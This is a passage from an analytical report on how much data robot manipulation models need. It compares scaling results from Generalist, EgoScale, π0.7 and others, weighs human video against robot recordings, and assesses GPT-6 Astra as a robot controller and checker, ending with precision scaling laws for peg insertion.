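Another experiment compared eight pretraining datasets that Generalist had collected with outside partners in different ways. The company concluded that quality and variety mattered more than volume. But the ranking of the datasets depended on the measure, so prediction error is an imperfect guide even to which data to buy. Pretraining on one dataset, which mixed two styles of collection, led to the highest average prediction error on two of the three groups of test tasks and the second highest on the other. The same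 dataset ranked best on two of the three groups by a second measure, which penalizes a model less for spreading its predictions across several plausible movements.

### From 64% to 99%

Generalist's next model, GEN-1, trained on more than half a million hours of data. The company published success rates on three tasks for GEN-1, GEN-0, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
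|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise in success rate from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining, since both versions share GEN-0's design. The rise from 64% to 99% is much harder to interpret. The dataset had not quite doubled, yet the failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. If failures had declined with data as slowly as they did in Xiaomi's test, the extra data would have reduced the failure rate only to about 30%.

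Generalist lists many other changes. For GEN-1, it used more compute and a more efficient pretraining method, improved post-training, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and changed how the model runs on the robot. It describes GEN-1 as a system rather than only a model. GEN-1 can also work faster than the people in its demonstrations, which we would not expect from a policy that only imitated them. Generalist attributes the speed partly to learning from experience.

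To measure how much the data contributed, Generalist would have to train GEN-1's design on GEN-0's dataset, or GEN-0's design on GEN-1's, and its announcement contains no such comparison. The result shows that a pretrained model can reach about 99% on some tasks with little robot data, but not that doubling the pretraining data again would bring harder tasks to that level.

### Learning a task from one example

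Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, looks at how little task data a pretrained model needs. Someone records a single 3-to-12-second demonstration with a pair of handheld grippers. An operator places the recording in the model's 30-second memory, and the robot attempts the task immediately, with no further training. The robot succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet.

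Generalist then trained the model with only ten adjustments to its parameters, using five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations), and average success rose to 83%. By comparison, Hugging Face's first training runs for shirt folding took 200,000 adjustments. The ten adjustments changed GEN-1.5's parameters by less than 0.15%, and Generalist suggests they mostly rearranged knowledge the model already had.

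Recording 10,000 tasks would take about 40 person-years at the pace of Lin's four collectors, but around 830 hours at GEN-1.5's five minutes per task. The figures aren't directly comparable, because GEN-1.5's tasks were short and simple, while Lin's policies had to work in places that weren't in their training data. Even so, pretraining appears to let a robot learn a first rough version of a skill from very little task data. Generalist's most reliable results still use more task data and more training.

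Some evidence suggests that this ability comes from more data. Generalist pretrained GEN-1.5 for over eight months, during which the number of adjustments it needed to learn a new task fell from hundreds to tens and eventually to one. But the company also added computing power and changed the model's architecture as the data grew, so the trend reflects all three.

### Prediction error and completed tasks

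The power laws in these studies all describe prediction error. Evidence about task completion comes from a few success rates per study, and in some cases the comparison changed other factors along with the data.

| Study | What rests on error alone | What rests on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Nothing major | Steady gains from 200 to 3,000 hours |
| Wei and colleagues | The exponents, 0.268 and 0.095 | The benefit of 4,000 hours over none |
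| *Mind to Hand* | The value of repeated data | Nothing about scaling |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Overfitting on small datasets | Gains from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, and from larger models |
| Wu, Lu and colleagues | Nothing major | Gains from 3,000 to 20,000 hours |
| Generalist, GEN-0 | The power law, and the limit on small models | Higher success with more pretraining |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | Nothing major | 99% on three tasks, with many changes besides data |
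| Generalist, GEN-1.5 | Continued improvement over eight months | 59% and 83% on ten short tasks |

There is reason not to use one of the exponents for error to forecast another company's progress. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* that models trained to imitate behavior follow the same types of power law as language models. But the numbers in those laws depended heavily on the task, the architecture and the tokenizer, which converts inputs such as images into units the network can process. The exponent of 0.268 therefore applies to one model design and one mixture of tasks, and Generalist's models differ in both.

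Design changes can also improve a robot without new data. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a pretraining method that preserves more of what a VLA learned from images and text and encourages it to represent similar movements on different robots in similar ways. The resulting model, trained only on public data with 16 graphics processors, outperformed several industry systems.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of design more directly. In their early experiments, they held the pretraining data at 245 hours and changed how a small model learned to represent images. The simplest version, which learned only from recorded movements, succeeded in 2% of simulated tasks under unfamiliar conditions. Also training it to predict future images raised the success rate to 27%, and further changes that kept it focused on motion raised it to 37%. A forecast that extends one of these models' data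 curves assumes that the model's design will stay fixed, but developers are changing designs every few months.

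## Does data from other robots, human hands and ordinary video help?

Most of the data behind those scaling curves came from robots or handheld grippers, which someone has to build and operate. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the public supply of robot recordings at about 20,000 hours. HumanNet, a collection of videos of people, has a million hours, more than 800,000 of them first-person. If recordings of other bodies can replace recordings of the robot being trained, developers have at least forty times as much usable data.

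### Why movements don't carry over

A robot demonstration pairs images with numbers, such as joint angles or commands, that apply only to robots with the same body. If turning one robot's elbow ten degrees brings its gripper to a sleeve, the same turn on an arm with longer links would carry the gripper past it. Human video contains no joint angles or robot commands, so it "leaves the robot's control problem underspecified", according to *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, a 2026 survey.

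A camera on someone's head also records the work from a different angle than one on a robot's wrist, and people move much faster than teleoperated robots. Even recordings from the same model of robot can be inconsistent. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes datasets that used different conventions for the joint angles of the same robot. The team discarded 81% of the recordings in one part of a public dataset because the commands didn't match the resulting motion.

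### Describing every body in the same terms

The Qwen team's remedy starts with a standard list of 80 numbers. Each arm gets 29 of them: seven joint angles, nine numbers for the position and orientation of the hand, one for the gripper's opening and twelve for finger joints. The other 22 are spare entries for features such as a moving base. Data from a one-armed robot with a gripper fills only the entries for that arm and gripper, and the rest stay at zero. The training program masks the unused entries, ignoring them when it calculates the error, so the zeros for missing fingers don't affect what the model learns.

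Datasets also measure hand positions from different reference points. The Qwen team therefore records each hand movement as a change from the current position, as seen from the camera, so a movement toward the left of the image has similar values for every robot. The model also receives the robot's actions from the previous few moments, which can indicate how that robot responds to commands. This can help because, as *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) points out, robots that look alike may move differently.

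For human video, software estimates the positions of the hand's joints in each frame. The Qwen team turns these into an imaginary gripper, with the thumb as one jaw and a point between the index and middle fingertips as the other. The midpoint between the jaws gives the gripper's position, and the distance between them gives its opening. Another program erases the person's arm and draws in a robot arm following the same path. The team then slows the motion by a factor of 1.7 to 4, depending on the dataset, to match the speed of robot data.

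The team turned 1,933 hours of human video into 24,808 hours of synthetic robot data by drawing 15 robots into the footage. This synthetic data made up about two-thirds of its training set. The robot varies between copies, but the tasks, rooms and objects are the same as in the original footage. The synthetic data is probably much less useful than 24,808 hours of new recordings, since Lin and colleagues found that repetition in familiar places soon stops helping.

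### From one robot to another

Open X-Embodiment, in 2023, was the first large attempt to pool robot data. Its collaborators combined 60 datasets, with more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, and trained a family of models called RT-X. Ma and colleagues report that mixing data from different robots made the policies more robust and improved their performance in situations absent from the training data (zero-shot performance). The pool held only about 2,000 to 3,000 hours of data, and the Qwen team kept about 600 of those hours for its own model.

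Much stronger evidence comes from π0.7, a model that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues report in *π0.7* that the company had recorded most of its laundry folding on lightweight two-armed robots, but none on its pair of UR5e industrial arms. The UR5e arms are longer and heavier, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. The model still folded shirts with them in 80% of attempts. Operators of the lightweight robots often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but the model reached straight down with the UR5e, which suits those arms better.

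The researchers also asked ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, with an average of 375 hours of practice, to fold shirts with the UR5e arms for the first time. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. The model therefore matched experts on an unfamiliar combination of robot and task, which is easier than matching them after practice.

The model's training data included other tasks on the UR5e arms, but no examples of that robot folding laundry. All the robots had two-jaw grippers, so the result supports pooling data among gripper robots but doesn't show whether skills transfer to hands with fingers. Physical Intelligence's earlier models managed some transfers between similar robots but fell behind as the differences between robots grew. The ability to use another robot's data therefore seems to be improving, although π0.7 differs from its predecessors in both data and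 design.

Pooling data may also sometimes do harm. In *HEX* (2026), researchers pretrained a humanoid's policy on data from several robots. Adding recordings from AgiBot robots cut its success rate from 80% to 47%, while adding recordings from another humanoid kept its performance strong. The two rates match 12 and 7 successes in 15 attempts, so each may rest on as few as 15 attempts. With that few, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The researchers suggest that pretraining data has to be relevant to the task as well as varied.

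Simulators can test the effect of varied robot bodies on a much larger scale. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (Ai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used 1,012 generated robots: humanoids and machines with four or six legs. Policies were trained on between 5% and 100% of the robots set aside for training, then tested on bodies they had never controlled. More training bodies could double the score, and adding bodies helped more than adding data from a few fixed ones. The gains leveled off at around 100 bodies for four- and six-legged robots, while humanoids kept improving.

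That study concerns walking, not handling objects. The policy also received an exact description of every joint, which is easy to supply in a simulator but impossible to supply for a person in a video. The study makes the general idea more plausible, but its numbers are little help in estimating how many kinds of hand a manipulation model would need in its training data.

### Learning from human hands

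Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, provide the clearest scaling test for human data. Working mainly at NVIDIA, they collected 20,854 hours of egocentric video from homes, shops and workshops. Software tracked each wrist and 21 points on each hand, then converted the motion into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The researchers pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and measured each model's action-prediction error on human video that it had not seen. They fitted the results with

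L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

where L is the error and D is the amount of data. The fit explains 99.8% of the variation. Zheng and colleagues define D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squared errors. The numbers make sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

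In this formula, each doubling of the data subtracts about 0.002, whereas a power law removes a fixed percentage. The line would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so it must bend before then. A power law drawn through its two ends would have an exponent of about 0.16, between the 0.268 and 0.095 that Wei and colleagues measured with handheld-gripper data.

The researchers then post-trained each model on difficult finger tasks, including separating one card from a deck, using tongs and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of pretraining to 0.71 with 20,000. The shortfall from a perfect score fell with an exponent of about 0.3, similar to the exponent for the failure rate in Xiaomi's test. At that rate, halving the remaining shortfall would take about ten times as much human video.

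Robot scores rose as prediction error fell, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the error is a good predictor of robot performance. Their evidence supports this only for models of one design. The five models differed only in their pretraining data, so both measures could improve together even if they were only weakly related in general. Lin and colleagues had already found that when two policies are trained with different methods, the one with the lower error can perform worse.

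Human video did not remove the need for robot data. Each task still used 100 teleoperated demonstrations, or 20 for rolling up a shirt. The researchers also tried an intermediate training stage, using about 50 hours of human data and four hours of robot data covering 344 tabletop tasks. The people wore tracking gloves and cameras that matched the robot's. After this stage, the model could learn a new task from one robot demonstration plus 100 matched human demonstrations per object. It scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing bottles. Models that skipped either the large-scale pretraining or the intermediate stage failed.

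Physical Intelligence found that human data may be useless to a model trained on too little robot data. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues recorded three to five hours of human video for each of several tasks. In one task, the robot data showed eggs being placed in cartons, but only the human video showed them being sorted by color. Adding the human video raised the share of eggs a broadly pretrained model sorted correctly from 57% to 78%, and its success rate at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32% to 71%.

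Models pretrained on no robot data, or on robot data with only a quarter of the usual variety, gained nothing from the same video. *EgoScale* seems to conflict with this, since its pretraining started with human video alone, but it used over a thousand times as much video and tracked the fingers in detail. A model has to learn how hands correspond to grippers, which it could do from varied robot data or, apparently, from a very large amount of human data followed by some robot training.

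### Video without recorded movements

Most video has no hand tracking, but developers have found other uses for it. π0.7 works with a second model that learned from web data to generate and edit images. This model generates a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and the robot moves to match it. The pictures improved shirt folding on the UR5e arms. Other researchers train a model to infer a code for whatever changed between two frames, then use the code in place of the missing movement data. According to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), LAPA, a model trained this way on human video, outperformed a VLA pretrained on a robot dataset.

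Training on general video alone can prepare a model poorly for robot tasks. Ma and colleagues post-trained Wan 2.2, a video-generation model, to place cups, sort fruit and stamp paper. It succeeded in 40% of attempts with familiar objects and none with new ones. Another version, which was trained on 5,000 hours of first-person video with estimated hand movements before post-training, succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90% with new ones. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the first-person view from that of the estimated movements.

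In the largest test so far, Dyna Robotics pretrained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of egocentric video without recorded actions. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, in the newsletter topicqueue, gives the average scores on 14 tasks after post-training on robot data.

| Human video | Average score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 20% | 80% |
| 10,000 hours | 28% | 72% |
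| 100,000 hours | 45% | 55% |
| 1 million hours | 53% | 47% |

Performance was still improving at a million hours, but slowly. Between the first and last rows, the shortfall fell with an exponent of about 0.08. At that rate, halving it would take roughly 8,000 times the data. Improvement was much faster in *EgoScale*, although the tasks, robots and training methods all differ.

The average also hides large jumps on individual tasks. The robot never turned a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of pretraining, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million hours. If that task was one of the 14 and all counted equally, it accounts for more than six of the last eight points. A smooth curve for the average may be a poor guide to when a robot will learn a particular task.

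### How many human hours replace a robot hour?

Ma and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of human video and robot recordings. They pretrained the same model on up to 5,000 hours of one or the other, then post-trained every version on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. On new recordings of those tasks, the error was 0.0067 after 5,000 hours of human video and 0.0071 after the same amount of robot data.

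The error with human video had fallen from 0.0080 at 100 hours. A straight line on a logarithmic scale between the two human results crosses 0.0071 at about 1,500 hours. By this estimate, 0.3 hours of human video was as effective as one hour of robot data. The line fits the intermediate points only moderately well, so the true figure could differ considerably.

Human video has the advantage because people produce movement sequences faster. In the researchers' 100-hour samples, the human video contained about 45,000 sequences and the robot data about 8,000. At those rates, 1,500 human hours contain around 675,000 sequences, compared with 400,000 in 5,000 robot hours. So each robot sequence was as useful as about 1.7 human ones, but people produced sequences more than five times as fast.

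On 25 tasks absent from post-training, no amount of robot data matched the human video. The error stayed near 0.025 however much robot data the model had, while 100 hours of human video reduced it to 0.0234 and 5,000 hours to 0.0204. This result probably reflects the variety of the data as much as the difference between human and robot bodies. The robot recordings came from a limited range of laboratory scenes, and the researchers kept the recorded tasks separate from the test tasks. Video of everyday life probably includes some activities similar to the test tasks.

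The comparison also relies on prediction error alone. The much higher success rates for human video in the abstract of *HumanScale* are relative to Wan 2.2, which had no robot pretraining, though the abstract appears to present them as relative to robot data.

Smaller studies compared how well robots completed tasks. *HubEgo-100K* describes two early ones. In EgoMimic, a policy trained on two hours of robot data and one hour of human data scored 128 points, while one trained on three hours of robot data scored 74. MimicPlay's researchers equated ten minutes of human play with about three hours of teleoperation. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a policy trained on 30 minutes of human video succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 65% for one trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation. Kareer and colleagues found human data about as useful as a similar amount of robot data for sorting eggs and tidying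 a dresser. Robot data was much better for clearing a table, where training on it led to a score of 65%, compared with 25% for human data.

| Comparison | Human hours to replace one robot hour |
|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, tasks in post-training | About 0.3 |
| Ma and colleagues, other tasks | No finite rate |
| EgoMimic | Less than 1 |
| MimicPlay | About 0.06, by its researchers' estimate |
| *HumanEgo* | Less than 1 |
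| Kareer and colleagues, eggs and dresser | About 1 |
| Kareer and colleagues, clearing a table | More than 1 |

For broad pretraining on tasks that a gripper can do, it is reasonable, and perhaps cautious, to assume that an hour of human data can replace an hour of robot data. This doesn't mean a developer could replace every robot hour. The exchange rates apply to particular mixtures of data, and the last few hours of robot data may be worth far more than the first few thousand replaced, because they teach the model to control its own body.

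### Force, touch and fingers

Some information is missing from video, however many hours there are. A person holding a thin plastic cup squeezes hard enough not to drop it but not so hard that it collapses. The image barely changes between too little force and too much, as *GIFT* (2026) points out, so a model cannot recover the right force from the pixels. Kareer and colleagues used only robot data to teach their model how far to open the gripper, and did not try to estimate this from their human video.

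Converting a hand into a gripper also loses much of what fingers do. Two jaws can copy a pinch, but they can't roll a screw between the fingertips or hold a pen while the thumb removes its cap. When Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on wrist movements but not finger movements, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Transfer between different robot hands has similar limits. In *CEI* (2026), transfer became harder as tasks involved more contact. One three-fingered hand opened a drawer almost as well as the original gripper, but struggled to stack cubes because its shape meant it had to hold them by the fingertips.

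Gloves with touch sensors can supply some of the missing information. *OSMO* (2025) describes a robot that learned to wipe a surface from human glove recordings alone and did significantly better than policies that relied on vision. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation*, tested harder tasks, such as turning a single page and screwing in a light bulb. For each task, they combined 1,000 human demonstrations with 150 from a robot. Their model averaged 70% over five tasks, with credit for partial completion. A version without touch scored 26%, and one trained only on human data scored zero.

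On three of the tasks, robot data alone also scored zero, and the score rose to 84% as the researchers added human demonstrations. This may be partly because all the robot demonstrations for a task used the same layout and table height, while the researchers varied both in the tests. More varied robot data might have helped too. But neither kind of data worked without the other on these tasks, so no exchange rate between the two can describe the result.

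For tasks like these, the million hours of existing video are much less useful because nobody recorded what the hands felt. Touch data has to come from people wearing sensors, and there is almost none so far.

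## Can a general-purpose AI model control a robot without a large robot dataset?

The models described so far learned movement from recordings of people or robots at work. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, may be an exception. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promotes the model for using computers, writing software and doing science. The following week, an OpenAI robotics employee posted a video of the model painting with a robot arm, and other people soon connected it to their own robots. If a model like this can handle objects without robot data, the timing of general dexterity depends much less on the supply of such data.

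### From a camera image to a moving arm

To pick up a block, Astra receives camera images and a written instruction. It reasons about where the block is and how to reach it, then writes out numbers for where the gripper should go. Ordinary control software moves the arm there, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats. The software finds the joint angles by inverse kinematics, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 explains in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). This standard calculation works backward from the gripper's position. In the simplest case, a flat arm has two links of lengths a and b, and its gripper must reach a point at distance r from the shoulder. The elbow then bends by an angle θ, where

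cos θ = (r² − a² − b²)/(2ab)

To reach 40 centimeters, an arm with two 30-centimeter links bends its elbow about 96 degrees from straight, while an arm with two 40-centimeter links bends it 120 degrees. Astra can give the same target position for both, and a formula converts it into joint angles for each arm. This avoids a large part of what makes robot data hard to pool, which is that joint angles apply to only one body. The formula doesn't help with differences between grippers or with how hard to squeeze.

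Language models had directed robots before, but mostly by planning tasks. In 2022, as Williams recounts, Google's SayCan system used one to split cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, while separate software produced the movements. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested several models on robots ranging from a simulated humanoid to a real four-legged machine. The models mostly failed when they commanded joints directly, but did useful work when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

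A general model can also write a program for the robot to run. NVIDIA's ASPIRE system has the model write control code, try it, trace a failure to its cause (such as a badly placed grip), and save whatever works in a library of skills. According to 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026), ASPIRE reached 99% success on 80 tasks in the LIBERO-Pro benchmark after NVIDIA switched it to Astra, and 100% on nine tasks from two other benchmarks. All these tasks are simulated, so failed attempts do little harm.

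### Bowls and puzzle pieces

In two tests reported by 机器之心, Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Both tasks involve finding an object, gripping it and carrying it to a target, but the recess requires more precise placement than the bowl, which tolerates an error of centimeters.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a fuller comparison at Toloka, a data company. A two-armed robot had to pick a named object out of three and put it into the correct one of two containers, in 20 fixed scenes. Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it steered the arms from camera images, while a conventional program it had written succeeded 30% of the time. Writing the program took one engineer a couple of evenings instead of the months a team once needed, but the program failed on almost every unusual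 shape, such as a clamp, because its rules didn't cover them. Astra did worst when it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, succeeding 25% of the time on an easier test with one object and one container. Toloka was comparing ways to use general models, so its results don't show whether a VLA trained for the job would have done better.

In October 2026, NVIDIA compared Astra with specialized policies on RoboLab-120, a simulated test of handling objects. Astra succeeded in 66.3% of attempts when it produced the movements directly and 74.8% when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to 宋 (2026) in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*. The best specialized policy reached 51%. Radar Digital (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* that this doesn't show that Astra is better on physical robots. A simulator can also pause while a model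 computes, as the one used by Berman and colleagues did, but physical objects keep moving.

Success was much lower in a broad test on real robots. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, has two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each, and people mark every failed grip and collision. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 41.2%, as 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model tied a knot in a rope. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

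Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark of simulated and real tasks, ahead of specialized models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Some of the benchmark's tasks involve insertion, and *RoboDojo* (2026) notes that small errors in the path can make these fail. An evaluation summarized in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that Astra understood these tasks well but had limited precise control.

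Controlling fingers or a whole body takes more coordination. The robotics company Galbot found in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) that Astra struggled to coordinate finger contacts when moving an object within a robot hand. Astra also directed a simulated humanoid through controllers already trained to move the whole body, and it outperformed the comparison methods on 13 of 30 tasks.

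### Eighteen seconds to decide

Scores like these depend on how much time the model is allowed. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) concludes that Astra can come close to the maximum score on many isolated benchmarks if it has well-designed supporting software, examples in its prompt and a large enough budget. Remaining problems include time and cost.

*Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (数智前线, 2026) reports a test in which Astra took 18.56 seconds to make one decision. Putting a pen into a holder took four hours and cost $55. Specialized models are far faster. Hugging Face's robot folded a flat shirt in an average of 41 seconds, and the table shows how many commands different controllers could issue in those 41 seconds.

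| Controller | Commands in 41 seconds |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, at 18.56 seconds per decision | 2 |
| Largest version of RT-2 (2023), at 1 to 3 per second | 41 to 123 |
| Hugging Face's shirt policy, at 30 per second | About 1,230 |
| The ideal rate of 50 per second | 2,050 |

The table somewhat exaggerates the gap, because one decision by Astra can move the gripper across a whole work surface, while one command from RT-2 moved it a few inches. Hugging Face's policy also produces commands in batches covering a second of movement, so it doesn't use a new camera image for each command. Still, two decisions are too few for folding a shirt, and would be too few for the BMW production line that 数智前线 uses as a comparison, where a robot has 37 seconds to load each part. Balance is harder still. When someone had Astra control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second, the run lasted only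 five seconds because the model couldn't keep up.

Toloka paid about $5 per attempt. A person who moves one object every ten seconds moves 360 an hour, and the same work would cost $1,800 at Toloka's price. Astra may still be cheaper for a job that comes up only a few times, because a specialized policy usually needs new demonstrations first. If recording them and training the policy cost $2,000, for example, Astra would cost less for a job that took fewer than 400 attempts. General models could therefore be useful for rare tasks long before they are economical for repetitive ones.

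### Did Astra learn from robot data?

Sources disagree about whether Astra did all this without robot data. 机器之心 writes that it needed no special robot training. The roboticist Kyle Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that OpenAI pretrained it on both egocentric and teleoperation data, and that this is why it can control robots on basic tasks. Vedder's only citation for this is a test of Astra on a robot, which can't reveal what was in the training data.

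Astra needed no robot-specific training in the sense that people connected it to their own robot arms without training it further, but OpenAI may have used robot data in pretraining. The company had suitable data. 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) reports that OpenAI began building a robot data laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025, and that about 100 people were collecting data there in three shifts by early 2026. But OpenAI may have kept those recordings for other models.

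The public evidence doesn't settle whether Astra's training included robot data. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement to Fortune that the company's researchers began the year expecting to base robot control on video-generation models such as Sora, but changed course when general models, including Astra, proved directly usable. This suggests that robot control was not a main aim of Astra's training, though the training could still have included some robot data.

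If Astra was trained without robot recordings, then text, images and training in reasoning are enough for rough handling of objects. A robot would then need less robot data to attempt a wide range of tasks than the scaling curves suggest. Progress would depend more on general AI models, whose development other industries already fund.

If Vedder is right, Astra is closer to a very large VLA. Its results would be further evidence that training on human video and teleoperation helps, though the number of hours used is unknown. The supply of recordings could still limit progress, and the improvement from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 might come partly from more robot data.

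Training the same model with and without the recordings would answer the question, but only OpenAI could run that experiment. Results from other companies' models are weaker evidence. *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (未尽研究, 2026) reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics at NVIDIA, rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 slightly above Astra in NVIDIA's code-writing system. Writing good robot programs therefore probably doesn't depend on anything unique to Astra's training data, though choosing gripper positions from images, which is a different skill, might.

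### Will general models take over robot control?

In November 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. It said the change would speed up its work on robots. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that OpenAI apparently sees robotics as "no longer a special problem." General models already power specialized tools for programmers and lawyers, and they could come to control robots too. But OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs after a reported quarterly operating loss of $10.9 billion, so the reorganization is weak evidence about what is technically possible.

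XDOF's results are better evidence. In two months, the average failure rate fell from 80.4% to 58.8%. At the rate failures declined with data in Xiaomi's test, an equal reduction would take nearly three times the pretraining data. This comparison is rough because the tasks are different, and a single two-month interval is not a trend. But a robotics company that uses a general model gets improvements like this without recording any data.

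Skeptics doubt that a very large model can react quickly enough. Going from 18.56 seconds per decision to 50 decisions a second would require a speedup of more than 900 times, which means halving the delay about ten times. Producing a second of movement at a time, as Hugging Face's policy does, would require only about four halvings, but the robot would then be slow to respond if a cup slipped or a connector jammed partway through that second. 数智前线 lists touch among Astra's strengths, so delicate contact may be difficult more because the model responds too late than because it misinterprets touch.

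Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, also told Williams that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, which would probably need a small local model in case the internet connection failed. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O’Shei, 2026) cites Russ Tedrake of MIT, who says that companies with robots on factory floors collect information about those sites that general datasets lack. A general model could learn from this data too, but only if its developer could get it.

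Some researchers expect these limits to be overcome. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to both reason and move well. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* acknowledges that general models are slow and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, but suggests that both problems can be solved. According to 未尽研究, most participants at the 2026 IROS robotics conference expected general and specialized models to have separate roles. That seems the safer expectation for the next few years, because a small model does much less computation per command and will stay faster even as large models speed up.

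### Using a general model as a checker

Developers can already combine a general-purpose model with a specialized robot model. In one arrangement, a vision-language-action (VLA) model proposes several possible movements and Astra reviews them before the robot acts. 数智前线 reports that this raised the VLA's success rate from 5.83% to 25.83% with no new data or retraining, though the robot still failed about three-quarters of the time. Those percentages would match 7 and 31 successes in 120 attempts.

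A simple calculation shows why checking helps and where it stops helping. Suppose the specialized model proposes k complete ways to do a task, each with an independent chance p of working. If the checker always recognizes a good one, the success rate is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5.83%, five proposals would give a success rate of about 26%, close to the reported result. The match may be a coincidence, because the real system reviews movements rather than complete attempts, and its proposals probably share some of the same mistakes. The formula does show that a checker's success depends on how good the proposals are. If the specialized model seats a connector once in a thousand tries, five proposals raise its success rate only to 0.5%.

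Astra does more in Galbot's combined system, where it corrects the choice of target and moves the gripper into a good starting position before π0.5 takes over for the contact. The system succeeded in 48% of attempts on a subset of RoboDojo and 38.7% on a simulated benchmark of household tasks for mobile robots. A similar system for robot hands succeeded in five of ten attempts. Galbot's view is that Astra makes useful decisions about a task but does not provide reliable physical control.

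Dividing the work this way would change which robot data is worth recording. If a general model can choose which object to pick up and what to do next, the specialized model needs fewer demonstrations of those choices. It would still need recordings of parts touching, slipping or jamming, and a developer might have to record many hours of ordinary work to capture a few minutes of these events.

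## Why do precision and reliability need so much more data?

GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl almost every time but rarely fitted a puzzle piece into its recess. Policies trained on demonstrations are also very sensitive to tolerance. In early experiments for *The Curse of Precision*, policies did unexpectedly badly at tight fits but often did much better when the fit was slightly looser. The paper then measured how much more data policies need for each extra millimeter of precision.

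### Fitting a peg into a hole

The researchers ran all of their experiments in a simulator. In the main task, a robot arm puts a square peg into a square hole with a clearance (the gap between the two) of 4 to 10 millimeters. The other tasks were stacking two narrow blocks and rolling a ball through a target. Software produced the demonstrations. The researchers used the same learning algorithm throughout, so that differences in success would come from the data and the required precision.

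At each level of precision, the failure rate followed a power law:

log(1 − SR) = a × log(N) + b

SR is the success rate and N is the number of demonstrations. The constant a is the negative of the scaling exponent, and b sets the overall level of failure. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(−1/a) times as much data. The table applies the law to the peg task. The demonstration counts assume base-2 logarithms because the published constants are consistent with one another in that base.

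| Clearance | a | Data needed to halve failures | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | −0.72 | 2.6 times | 350 | 3,300 |
| 7 mm | −0.58 | 3.3 times | 640 | 10,000 |
| 6 mm | −0.49 | 4.1 times | 1,400 | 36,000 |
| 5 mm | −0.35 | 7.2 times | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 mm | −0.19 | 38 times | 5,300 | 25 million |

A tighter fit needs more data both to reach basic competence and to make each further improvement. The 4 mm task takes about 15 times as many demonstrations as the 10 mm task to reach 50% success, and thousands of times as many to reach 90%.

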